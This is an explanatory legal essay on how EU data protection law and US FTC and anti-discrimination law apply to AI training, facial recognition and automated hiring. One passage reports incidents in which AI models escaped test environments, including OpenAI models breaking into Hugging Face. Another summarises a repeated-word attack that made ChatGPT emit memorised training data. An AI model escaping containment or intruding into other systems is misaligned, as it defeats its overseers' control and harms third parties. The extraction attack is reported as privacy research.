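On 18 March 2026 the Rome court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) annulled the whole decision for lack of jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, but it incorporated an Irish subsidiary in March 2023. The Irish authority recognised that subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened the penalty proceedings. The court held that the Garante should then have sent the file to the Irish authority, because jurisdiction can move until an authority takes a final decision.

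The Garante had argued that it could keep jurisdiction over the breaches already complete by that date, and it had sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The court replied that nobody can classify a breach as complete or continuing without examining the merits, and that jurisdiction must be settled first. It did not consider OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal.

Lawyers disagree about what follows from the Court of Rome's annulment. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the alleged breaches (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape*, find the ruling unpersuasive. As PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) summarises their argument, the court took the case from Italy without deciding that Ireland has power over conduct that preceded OpenAI's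 arrival there. OpenAI had to report the March 2023 breach within 72 hours, but its Irish subsidiary did not exist until the fourth day. If they are right, no authority can penalise the failure to report, and any foreign developer could launch first and set up a subsidiary once investigations begin.

Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) lists the annulment as the latest event in its timeline, and in June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court. The Cross-Border Data Forum counts the fine as the only final enforcement decision by any European authority over the launch of ChatGPT. Nobody showed that the wording of the provisions on training was inadequate. The case bypassed them because the rules on jurisdiction did not provide for a service that reached the whole continent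 before its owner had an office there.

### Meta and the Cologne court

Meta plans its training from its European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission was its lead authority from the start. In June 2024 the commission persuaded Meta to pause a plan to train models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram, and then asked the EDPB for the guidance that became Opinion 28/2024. Meta resumed the plan in May 2025 with clearer notices, a simpler way to object, measures to remove identifying details, and filters on the model's output.

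A German consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on users' public posts before the training began on 27 May 2025. The court refused on 23 May. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and saw no less intrusive means that would work as well, given how much data training requires. In balancing the interests of Meta and its users, it gave weight to the posts being public and already findable through search engines. Meta had also told its users what it planned, and they could object or make their posts private.

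The court departed from the strict reading of Article 9 on sensitive data. It held that where a post contains sensitive information about someone else, the prohibition applies only once that person asks for its removal, an idea it took from the Court of Justice's case law on search engines. For this kind of processing, the court reinterpreted a prohibition worded to apply from the outset as something closer to a right to complain.

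The ruling carries limited weight as a precedent because the court formed only a provisional view in summary proceedings, and no further appeal was available. Much of its reasoning also depended on Meta being able to notify its own users. A company that scrapes Anna's running forum cannot notify its members this way, and Meta could not notify people who appear in other users' posts but have no account. The Irish authority had more success against X. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop the company from training its Grok chatbot on European users' public posts, and X agreed to suspend that processing permanently.

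### Whether a model contains personal data

If a trained model contains personal data, everyone who stores it needs a lawful basis, and a person's right to erasure may extend to the model. If it does not, the GDPR covers only the data collection and training beforehand and the users' questions and the model's answers afterwards.

The Hamburg data protection authority argued in a discussion paper of July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and records only mathematical relationships between them, so the parameters hold no retrievable entry about a particular person. It added that extracting anything specific would often take disproportionate effort. The authority concluded that merely storing a model is not processing under the GDPR, that people can exercise their rights over inputs and outputs but not over the model, and that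 unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful.

Research on memorisation, in which a model reproduces passages of its training text word for word, is the main evidence on the other side:

- Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated a large volume of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2021 and checked 1,800 of the likeliest candidates for memorised passages. They confirmed 604, of which 46 contained the names of private individuals and 32 contained contact details.
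- In a 2022 study of the open model GPT-J, Carlini and colleagues estimated that it had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data. Memorisation increased with the size of the model and with the number of times a passage appeared in the data.
- Milad Nasr and colleagues found in 2023 that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it break off and emit training data. For about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages. In the sample of outputs they examined for personal details, 16.9 per cent contained memorised ones.

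These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that a model stores no personal data. A phone number can be retrievable even though no single parameter holds it, just as a compressed file contains a photograph without containing recognisable pixels. The Hamburg paper is more convincing about the ordinary case. Models do not reproduce most of their training text, and they are much less likely to reproduce a post that appeared once on a small forum than a press release copied across hundreds of sites. OpenAI also blocked the repeated-word trick after the researchers reported it, and rates measured on one model are a poor guide to the next.

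Opinion 28/2024 takes a position between the two. It treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both that anyone could extract training data about individuals directly from the model and that ordinary questions would bring out such data. The developer has to document this, for example by testing the model against known attacks. A model from which researchers can extract thousands of passages for $200 would have difficulty meeting that test. Output filters help with the second condition but do not alter the parameters, so they offer little protection once a developer has released the model for download.

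The Court of Justice has since complicated the matter in *EDPS v SRB* (case C-413/23 P, 4 September 2025), a dispute over comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that had wound up the bank, collected the comments, replaced the names with codes and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the board had the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the board should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

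The Court held that coded data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. It depends on whether the holder can reasonably identify the people concerned, so the comments might not have been personal data in Deloitte's hands. But the duty to inform applied to the board when it collected the comments, and they were personal data from the board's perspective. The Court set aside the lower court's judgment in the board's favour and sent the case back.

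This reasoning could produce different answers for different holders of a language model. A developer that keeps the training data can check whether a name and address in an output are real, but a firm that only sends questions to the model may have no practical means to do so. Opinion 28/2024, which is nine months older, also counts the means that "another person" could reasonably use, which would bring more models within the GDPR. The Court has not yet ruled on a language model, so it is uncertain which approach would prevail.

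### The Digital Omnibus and the AI clause

The Commission tried to settle these questions by legislation in its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025, which would also rewrite Article 22. A new Article 88c would state that companies may develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, and people would have an unconditional right to object. A new Article 9(2)(k) would allow sensitive data to remain in training sets where removing it would take disproportionate effort. The proposal would also change the definition of personal data so that identifiability depends on who holds the data.

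Member states changed their minds about the AI clause several times. The Council kept the clause in its working text for a while but rejected it in a draft of 15 April 2026. Agence Europe (2026) noted that this went further than the EU's data protection authorities, who had accepted the clause provided that legislators added safeguards. The Irish Presidency restored an article in October.

| Text | AI clause | Objection to AI training | Sensitive data in training sets |
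|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, November 2025 | Article 88c | Unconditional | May stay if removal is disproportionate |
| Council draft, 21 May 2026 | Recital 33a only | Ordinary right | Only "incidental and residual" data; erase it once found, with narrow exceptions |
| Council mandate, 21 October 2026 | Article 88bis | Ordinary right under Article 21 | Only incidental and residual data; erase it, or keep it out of outputs if erasure is technically impossible |

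A recital can guide how an article is interpreted but cannot create a rule by itself. The mandate also bears on the erasure problem. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes it as requiring a company that cannot delete sensitive data to stop that data from appearing in answers or reaching third parties. If the clubmate's message about Anna's knee could not be removed from the model, a filter would in effect satisfy the law.

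The Council left the definition of personal data unchanged. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, had warned that the Commission's version would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Part of the Commission's idea has nevertheless returned in a new Article 25a. According to Cornelißen, the article treats pseudonymised data as not personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind it, but the data becomes personal again if that party passes it to someone who can.

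### The dispute over the reform

Supporters of an AI article argue that the existing law leaves developers uncertain. Barczentewicz thinks the Commission's clause is needed to settle questions that the EDPB deliberately left open, and he points out that nobody can crawl the web without collecting some sensitive data. He writes for the International Center for Law & Economics, which had lobbied the Commission in March 2026 to adopt both AI provisions, so he is not a neutral observer. He describes the original proposal as a bargain in which developers got a clearer legal basis and the public got an unconditional right to object. By that measure, the October mandate restores the clearer legal basis for developers but leaves the public with only the ordinary right to object.

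Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation". noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that companies would automatically have an overriding interest whenever they use data "in the context of AI", including decades-old posts by people who were never their customers. It adds that the safeguards the Council inserted only repeat duties that already apply. Cornelißen reads the proposed article differently, because it refers to the existing legitimate-interest provision, which includes weighing the person's interests.

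Cornelißen's reading fits the wording better, and the claim that training would be automatically lawful goes too far. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* makes a more careful version of the same objection, aimed at the Commission's draft. Even if the test formally stays the same, judges and regulators could treat a dedicated article as a sign that legislators have already struck the balance in favour of AI. The risk is realistic because courts tend to assume that legislators meant a new article to change something. The risk would matter most in the third step, where Anna's case is strongest.

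Some critics object to the clause's form as much as its effect. EDRi argues that a lawful basis for one technology undermines the GDPR's technological neutrality and invites requests for further exceptions. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia raised the same objection in the Council, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Marina Kaljurand, one of the two members leading the European Parliament's work on the package, had warned in January that the "technological neutrality of the GDPR will no longer exist", but she was speaking about a different provision, which lets AI developers process sensitive data deliberately to detect bias. Legislators have since placed that provision in the AI Act.

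The neutrality objection has practical force. Suppose a market research firm scrapes Anna's forum and counts injuries with a few hand-written rules, while a competitor does the same with a trained model. Only the competitor could cite an article written for AI, although its analysis would be no better for Anna. Firms would then have a reason to describe ordinary data analysis as AI. Supporters of such an article can answer that the neutral rules have had enough time, because four years after ChatGPT's release no European court has given a final ruling on whether training on scraped data is lawful. But that delay has a lot to do with jurisdiction and regulators' preference for negotiation, which a new article on lawful basis would not change.

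Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate. noyb names Germany among the supporters of the AI article, and Germany's objections concerned other issues. The government wanted better protection for trade secrets, according to Cornelißen, and a prior assessment of the package's effects, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

Parliament aims to adopt its position in February 2027, but its two lead negotiators disagree openly. Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, said in the autumn that she would accept no compromises on data protection. Her conservative colleague Aura Salla wants "a real deregulation agenda" and believes that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. They are working through more than 1,500 amendments to their first draft, Ströbele Romero reports. Meanwhile, developers who train on European data have to rely on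 an EDPB opinion that does not bind the courts and a provisional ruling from Cologne.

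## The US ban on unfair and deceptive practices

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. When a company misuses personal data or sells software that does not work, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the federal agency most likely to act. It usually relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which has banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" since 1938.

### How the tests took shape

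When Congress created the FTC in 1914, a Senate committee considered listing the unfair practices it wanted to stop. It decided against a list because businesses could invent other practices even if the law named twenty. Congress therefore banned "unfair methods of competition" in general and left the commission to identify them.

The law's original wording protected competitors better than consumers. In 1931 the Supreme Court set aside an FTC order against the seller of a weight-loss remedy because the agency had not shown that the misleading advertising harmed rival firms. The 1938 amendment, which added unfair or deceptive acts or practices, let the FTC act on harm to consumers without showing harm to competitors.

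The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A company breaks the law if its claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it would probably affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove intent or, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes, show that any particular consumer was deceived.

Unfairness has a more troubled history. In 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television advertisements for sugary foods during children's programmes. As Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts, the Washington Post's editorial board mocked the agency as a "great national nanny", and Congress curbed its powers. In 1980 the commission committed itself to a narrower test, which Congress wrote into the act in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it meets three conditions:

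- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

The commission may cite public policy as supporting evidence but not as its main reason.

### Rite Aid's cameras

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops from at least October 2012 to July 2020, according to Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*. It built a database of people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. Software compared shoppers' faces with the stored images and alerted employees when it found a match.

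Such software turns each face into a list of numbers and reports a match when two lists are close enough. Even with a low error rate, most alerts can be wrong. Suppose 1,000 people enter a shop in a day, one of them is in the database, and the software wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. Employees will receive about five false alerts and at most one correct alert. Poor images raise the error rate, and ABC7's *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores* reports that many of Rite Aid's tens of thousands of images were low-quality.

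The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's facial recognition system produced thousands of false matches. They were most frequent where Black or Asian residents were the largest group, according to Steptoe's *Continuing Its Focus on AI, FTC Punishes Rite Aid*. In one five-day period, the system sent more than 900 alerts to over 130 shops about a single stored image. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that employees followed customers, accused them of theft or called the police, and searched some of them, including an 11-year-old girl.

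The first condition of the unfairness test is substantial injury. The FTC's 1980 policy statement said that emotional harm is not ordinarily enough, so it mattered that Rite Aid employees had also searched people and ordered them out of shops where they bought medicine. The second condition, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, was easier to meet because Rite Aid did not tell customers about the camera system and discouraged employees from mentioning it.

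Preventing theft is a benefit, so the third condition depended on what Rite Aid could have done differently. The FTC said in its announcement that the company had failed to keep out low-quality images, track false matches or train staff properly. Rite Aid later required employees to report bad matches through new software but did not check that they did. These precautions would have prevented much of the injury while keeping most of the benefit.

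The FTC extended Section 5 to machine learning without having to decide whether human involvement was meaningful, the question that has dominated disputes about Article 22 of the GDPR. A European court might have had to ask that question about Rite Aid, whose employees decided how to respond to each alert. Section 5's unfairness test applies whether a person, a machine or both caused the injury.

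It is less clear how far the test covers racial differences in error rates. Section 5 does not mention discrimination, and the FTC treated these differences as part of an injury that Rite Aid should have looked for. In 2023 a federal court in Texas held that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could not use nearly identical wording in its own statute to police discrimination as such.

The FTC filed its case on 19 December 2023 together with a settlement, so no court ruled on its allegations. Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations about facial recognition. Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) explains that the FTC also had an advantage it lacks against most companies, because it alleged that Rite Aid had broken a 2010 order on data security. Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for five years and to run a monitoring programme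 if it later resumed certain uses, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*.

### Deleting the model

The FTC can order a company to stop an unlawful practice and can ask a federal court for an injunction, but Congress gave it no specific power over software or models. A company that has trained a model on wrongly obtained data can delete the data and keep most of the benefit.

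The FTC applied the ban to facial recognition in its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The company had told users it would not use facial recognition on their photos unless they turned the feature on, but for most users it was on by default and they could not turn it off. Everalbum also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and it used some users' photos to develop facial recognition technology that it sold to businesses. The settlement required it to delete both the photos from closed accounts and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

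In 2022 the FTC obtained a similar order against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, over a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The agency alleged that they had collected children's data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. The companies agreed to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. The Rite Aid order also covered algorithms built from the company's images. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, praised that requirement in *FTC Targets Rite Aid's Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*.

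The FTC thus created a remedy for machine learning without new legislation, more than three years before the EU's data protection authorities advised that they could order a model deleted. But the companies in these cases agreed to the remedy, so the courts have not tested whether the agency could impose it on a company that objected. The models were also narrow and fairly cheap to replace. A developer told to delete a general-purpose model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars would almost certainly fight the order, and a court might find it excessive if the unlawful data were a tiny part of the training set.

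### Refunds after *AMG Capital*

The FTC has less power when it seeks money. For about four decades, it asked federal courts to order refunds in the same lawsuits in which it sought injunctions. In *AMG Capital Management v FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lender, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision the agency had relied on authorises only injunctions.

Suppose a company sells 10,000 people a $50 AI tool that does not work as advertised. Before the ruling, a single lawsuit could have stopped the sales and returned $500,000 to customers. Now, unless the company has broken a specific FTC rule, the agency must win an administrative case before it can go to court to get refunds. There it must prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, which is much harder when a company carelessly deployed a faulty system than when it lied.

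Section 5's general wording covers the conduct, but its weak remedies leave some of it unpunished. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. It could seek a penalty from WW because Congress had authorised penalties for breaches of the children's privacy rules. Companies may still agree to pay in a settlement, but they have less reason to do so when the agency would struggle to win the money in court.

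### False claims about AI

Most of the FTC's AI cases are simpler than Rite Aid. In September 2024 it announced actions against five companies under the name Operation AI Comply. Its staff described three of the cases as familiar deceptive business opportunity schemes, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*.

A fourth company, DoNotPay, sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had employed no lawyers to check the quality of its output. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop comparing its service to a human lawyer without evidence. The commission made the order final in January 2025.

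The FTC kept pursuing these cases after the administration changed that month. In April 2025 it accused Workado of claiming that its tool could identify AI-written text with 98 per cent accuracy. In independent tests on general text, the tool's accuracy was 53 per cent, little better than chance. Workado had trained the model only on academic writing. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 for falsely claiming to offer an AI marketing service called "Active Listening".

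In these cases, the FTC applied Section 5 as written. It compared a seller's claim with the evidence, as it had long done with other products, and did not have to examine the model's inner workings to show that 53 percent accuracy fell short of the advertised 98 percent.

### Rytr, sued and then released

Rytr, the fifth company in Operation AI Comply, sold an AI writing assistant with a tool that generated customer reviews. It had made no false claim about its product. The FTC alleged that the tool could write detailed, genuine-sounding reviews from very little input and that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*.

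The agency charged that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive others and that the tool was unfair because its likely only use was to produce fake reviews. In December 2024 the Democratic majority approved a settlement that banned Rytr from offering any such service, while the two Republican commissioners dissented.

A year later, with only Republican commissioners remaining, the commission cancelled the settlement and rejected both charges in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. Past cases on supplying the means of deception involved companies that wrote misleading sales material, sold an inherently deceptive product, or knew or had reason to know that a customer would break the law. The 2024 complaint included no evidence that anyone had published a fake review made with Rytr. Andrew Ferguson, one of the dissenters and by then chairman, had argued that the same theory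 would condemn makers of pencils and paper.

The commission said the unfairness charge did not meet the first condition because the complaint did not adequately allege any injury to consumers. It also found that the previous majority had dismissed the tool's benefits without evidence, even though customers could use it to draft honest reviews.

The statute had not changed between the two decisions. The reversal either left Section 5 unenforced against tools like Rytr's, as the 2024 majority's view implies, or corrected an overreach, as the current majority believes. The current majority's view is stronger on the facts alleged, because an unfairness case needs an injury and this complaint relied on what customers might do. Posting fake reviews remains illegal under a separate FTC rule that took effect in October 2024.

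The commission also had a policy reason to reopen the case. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told the commission to review past orders and set aside those that "unduly burden AI innovation". Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls the Rytr decision the first FTC action to carry out that instruction. A company that had settled an equally weak case about printed templates would not have received this review, so the agency was no longer enforcing the technology-neutral statute neutrally.

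### The dispute over state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that tried to use Section 5 against state regulation of AI. It gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal law overrides, or "preempts", state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The agency published only a proposal, on 1 July 2026, nearly four months late. It voted 2–0 to seek public comment (FTC, 2026).

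According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC assumes that AI companies have promised, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems will try to give users accurate answers. A company that secretly steers its system towards another goal, such as an ideological one, may therefore be deceiving its customers. Errors caused by the limits of the technology do not count as deception, and according to Spencer Fane (2026), neither does blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks. A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims prominently, but a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

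The FTC's main target is Colorado, whose original AI act imposed broad duties to prevent discriminatory results. In May 2026, before the act took effect, legislators replaced it with a lighter law focused on disclosure, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The FTC thinks even the new law could lead developers to alter outputs, because they might be liable for discrimination by their customers.

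Suppose a developer adjusts a tool that ranks job applicants so that it rejects fewer older people. In the FTC's view, the developer misleads an employer who expects the most accurate ranking unless it discloses the adjustment, even if it made the adjustment to comply with state law. If disclosure prevents the deception, however, the developer can obey both laws by telling the employer, so the laws do not directly conflict. The FTC could still argue that the state law is an obstacle to federal policy because such adjustments are hard to disclose fully, but this is a much weaker basis for displacing a state statute.

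Groups that often disagree about regulation have criticised the plan. The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the EU's proposed AI exceptions to the GDPR, thinks the established forms of implied preemption "fit poorly with the FTC Act". The think tank TechFreedom had objected before the proposal appeared, noting in its *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) that the FTC's earlier policy statements summarised settled law, whereas none of the agency's AI consumer cases appears to have led to a decision on the merits.

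Comments closed on 31 July. Days later, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argued in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Even a final statement would only announce how the FTC intends to enforce the law, and would not bind a court or suspend Colorado's act.

The theory would also extend deception well beyond the Workado case, in which the seller had stated a figure that others could check. Under the proposal, the agency would infer the promise, then judge whether an answer is inaccurate or merely conflicts with one view of a disputed subject.

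### The investigations of 2026

In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots and children, which Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) called a rare rebuke from the Trump administration. A year later, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over the safety of their products, according to Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026).

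On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. The demands followed incidents in which models escaped their test environments, including one in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

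The request for marketing materials points to a deception case, which would be easier to bring than an unfairness case. If a developer told customers that its safeguards worked and its own records show otherwise, the FTC can use the ordinary deception test. To prove unfairness, the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers, but the victim of a break-in during internal testing may be another company. The FTC would also have to weigh the injury against the benefits of the research.

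### Whether the standard gives enough warning

Section 5 can look like a success for general drafting. The FTC has applied a 1938 prohibition and a 1994 test to facial recognition and AI text detectors without needing an AI statute from Congress. Both Democratic and Republican majorities have used the same test to bring cases over false claims.

Critics reply that companies learn what the law requires only after someone has been hurt. Rite Aid stopped using its facial recognition system in July 2020, but the FTC did not issue its policy statement on biometric data until May 2023. Rite Aid had some warning, though, because FTC staff had published nonbinding best practices for facial recognition in October 2012, about when the company started using its system.

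Courts have given the critics limited support. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected the hotel group Wyndham's argument that it had no fair notice that the ban on "unfair" practices could apply to its data security. Hackers had broken into its systems three times, and the court thought the cost-benefit test was sufficient warning. In 2018 another appeals court overturned an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order's command to run a reasonable security programme was too vague to enforce.

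Settlements fill some of the gap, since lawyers study them to advise other clients. The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in 2014 that FTC privacy settlements work much like judge-made law. *Rytr* weakens that argument, because a new FTC majority can withdraw a settlement more easily than a judge can ignore a precedent. Unfairness claims are more vulnerable to such reversals than deception claims, because commissioners must weigh benefits against harms and may disagree about the balance.

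Elections alone, however, do not explain the FTC's enforcement. The chairman who released Rytr, citing AI innovation, was demanding documents from the leading AI developers ten months later, after a series of safety incidents and the administration's response to them. A company still cannot predict the agency's priorities from the statute. When the agency is passive, consumers cannot enforce Section 5 themselves because it gives them no right to sue. They and their state governments have to use state consumer laws, such as California's Unfair Competition Law. On the day the FTC sent its October demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot.

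The FTC can also write binding rules under Section 5. The rules specify in advance what companies must not do, and they restore the agency's ability to seek refunds and penalties directly in court. The procedure is slow, and the rule on fake reviews took almost two years from the first notice to the final text. A court can also strike down a rule that goes beyond the statute. In August 2022 the commission began a much broader rulemaking on commercial surveillance and automated decisions, but it never proposed a rule.

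## US employment discrimination law and automated hiring

Job applicants can sue under federal statutes that, unlike Section 5 of the FTC Act, expressly prohibit discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) covers disability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces all three. Before suing, an applicant must file a complaint, called a charge, with the commission, which can investigate, sue, or leave the applicant to sue alone.

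### From *Griggs* to the 1991 act

Duke Power, a utility in North Carolina, had openly confined the Black workers at one of its plants to the lowest-paid department. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new employees in the better departments to pass two general aptitude tests, in addition to holding a high school diploma. In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of its Black men. White employees hired before these requirements were still doing the same jobs well without a diploma.

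In *Griggs v Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer can violate Title VII without intending to discriminate. The statute also prohibits neutral practices that shut out a protected group unless business necessity justifies them, a kind of discrimination lawyers call disparate impact. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but Duke Power had not shown that its tests or diploma requirement measured ability to do the work. Similar claims exist in housing and credit law.

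The Court made these claims harder to win in 1989. Congress reversed most of that decision in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote three steps into Title VII:

1. The applicant identifies a particular employment practice and shows that it causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would meet its needs with less disparate impact.

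The first step has an exception that suits machine learning well, though Congress did not write it for that purpose. If the elements of a decision-making process cannot be separated for analysis, the applicant may challenge the whole process as one practice. An applicant can therefore challenge a model with millions of parameters without showing which of them caused the disparity.

The 1991 act did not add these steps to the ADEA. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims by older employees in 2005, but an employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to prove than business necessity.

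### Measuring the disparity

The EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

Suppose a screening model passes 300 of 500 applicants from group A and 180 of 400 from group B. The pass rates are 60 per cent and 45 per cent. The second is 0.75 of the first, so the model falls short of the four-fifths rule. Passing 12 more people from group B would have met the rule, because 192 of 400 is 48 per cent, which is four-fifths of 60.

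The rule is easy to apply but ignores the number of applicants, so courts also consider whether a gap is too large to be a coincidence.

| Group A passes | Group B passes | Ratio | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 500 | 180 of 400 | 0.75 | Very unlikely (less than 1 in 100,000) |
| 6 of 10 | 9 of 20 | 0.75 | Easily |
| 48,000 of 50,000 | 46,000 of 50,000 | 0.96 | Practically impossible |

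The third model comfortably meets the four-fifths rule, yet it rejects group B at twice the rate of group A. A single employer rarely gets 100,000 applicants for comparable jobs, but a software company that screens for many employers does. The four-fifths threshold worked as a rough filter for one firm's paper tests, but it can miss real disparities at that scale.

In *Title VII and AI* (2023), a document without the force of law, the EEOC explained how the statute applies to software. It described the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb and warned employers that they could be responsible for tools they bought from vendors. The commission removed the document from its website in January 2025.

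### Whether accuracy is a defence

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst explained how a model can discriminate without anyone intending it. The developer has to define a "good employee" as something measurable, such as staying for two years, and some definitions favour one group. The training examples may record the prejudices of past managers or include few people from some groups. The available data may describe some groups less precisely than others. Even if the developer removes race from the data, a postcode or a college can stand in for it.

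Title VII's ban on intentional discrimination does not cover most of the bias that hiring models learn from data. Barocas and Selbst doubted that disparate impact law would do much better, because employers can defend a practice that causes a disparity by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Developers choose a model for its ability to predict, so once a court accepts that the predicted outcome matters for the job, a model that predicts it well will look job-related almost by definition. The defence could then excuse the disparity even where the model had learned a pattern produced by past discrimination.

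How well accuracy works as a defence for a hiring model depends on what the model predicts. A model trained on Duke Power's personnel files from 1965 would learn that white men succeed in skilled jobs, since the company had never let a Black worker try one, and it would match those files very accurately. A court could reject the defence under *Griggs* because the files do not measure ability. The defence is harder to reject where the outcome is a fair measure of performance, such as sales per month, and groups of applicants differ on it for reasons that began long before they applied.

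Barocas later helped develop a reply that relies on the third step. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), by Emily Black, John Logan Koepke, Pauline Kim, Barocas and Mingwei Hsu, starts from a technical finding called model multiplicity. Developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate overall but make their mistakes about different people. Changing the random starting values, selecting different data or removing one input can be enough to produce such a model.

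Suppose the developer of the screening model trains a second version that ignores gaps in employment. Both versions correctly predict 80 per cent of outcomes on past cases held back from training. The second passes 290 of the 500 people in group A (58 per cent) and 200 of the 400 in group B (50 per cent), a ratio of 0.86. The employer loses no accuracy by switching, so it cannot claim to need the first version. Black and colleagues conclude that companies should have a duty to look for such alternatives before using a model.

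In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Barocas (2024) point out that a model that looks fairer on the data used to search for it may be no fairer with new applicants. They therefore argue that courts would have to judge whether a search for a less discriminatory model was reasonable instead of relying on a formula. They also found mathematical limits on how efficiently a company can search, but considered these limits weak.

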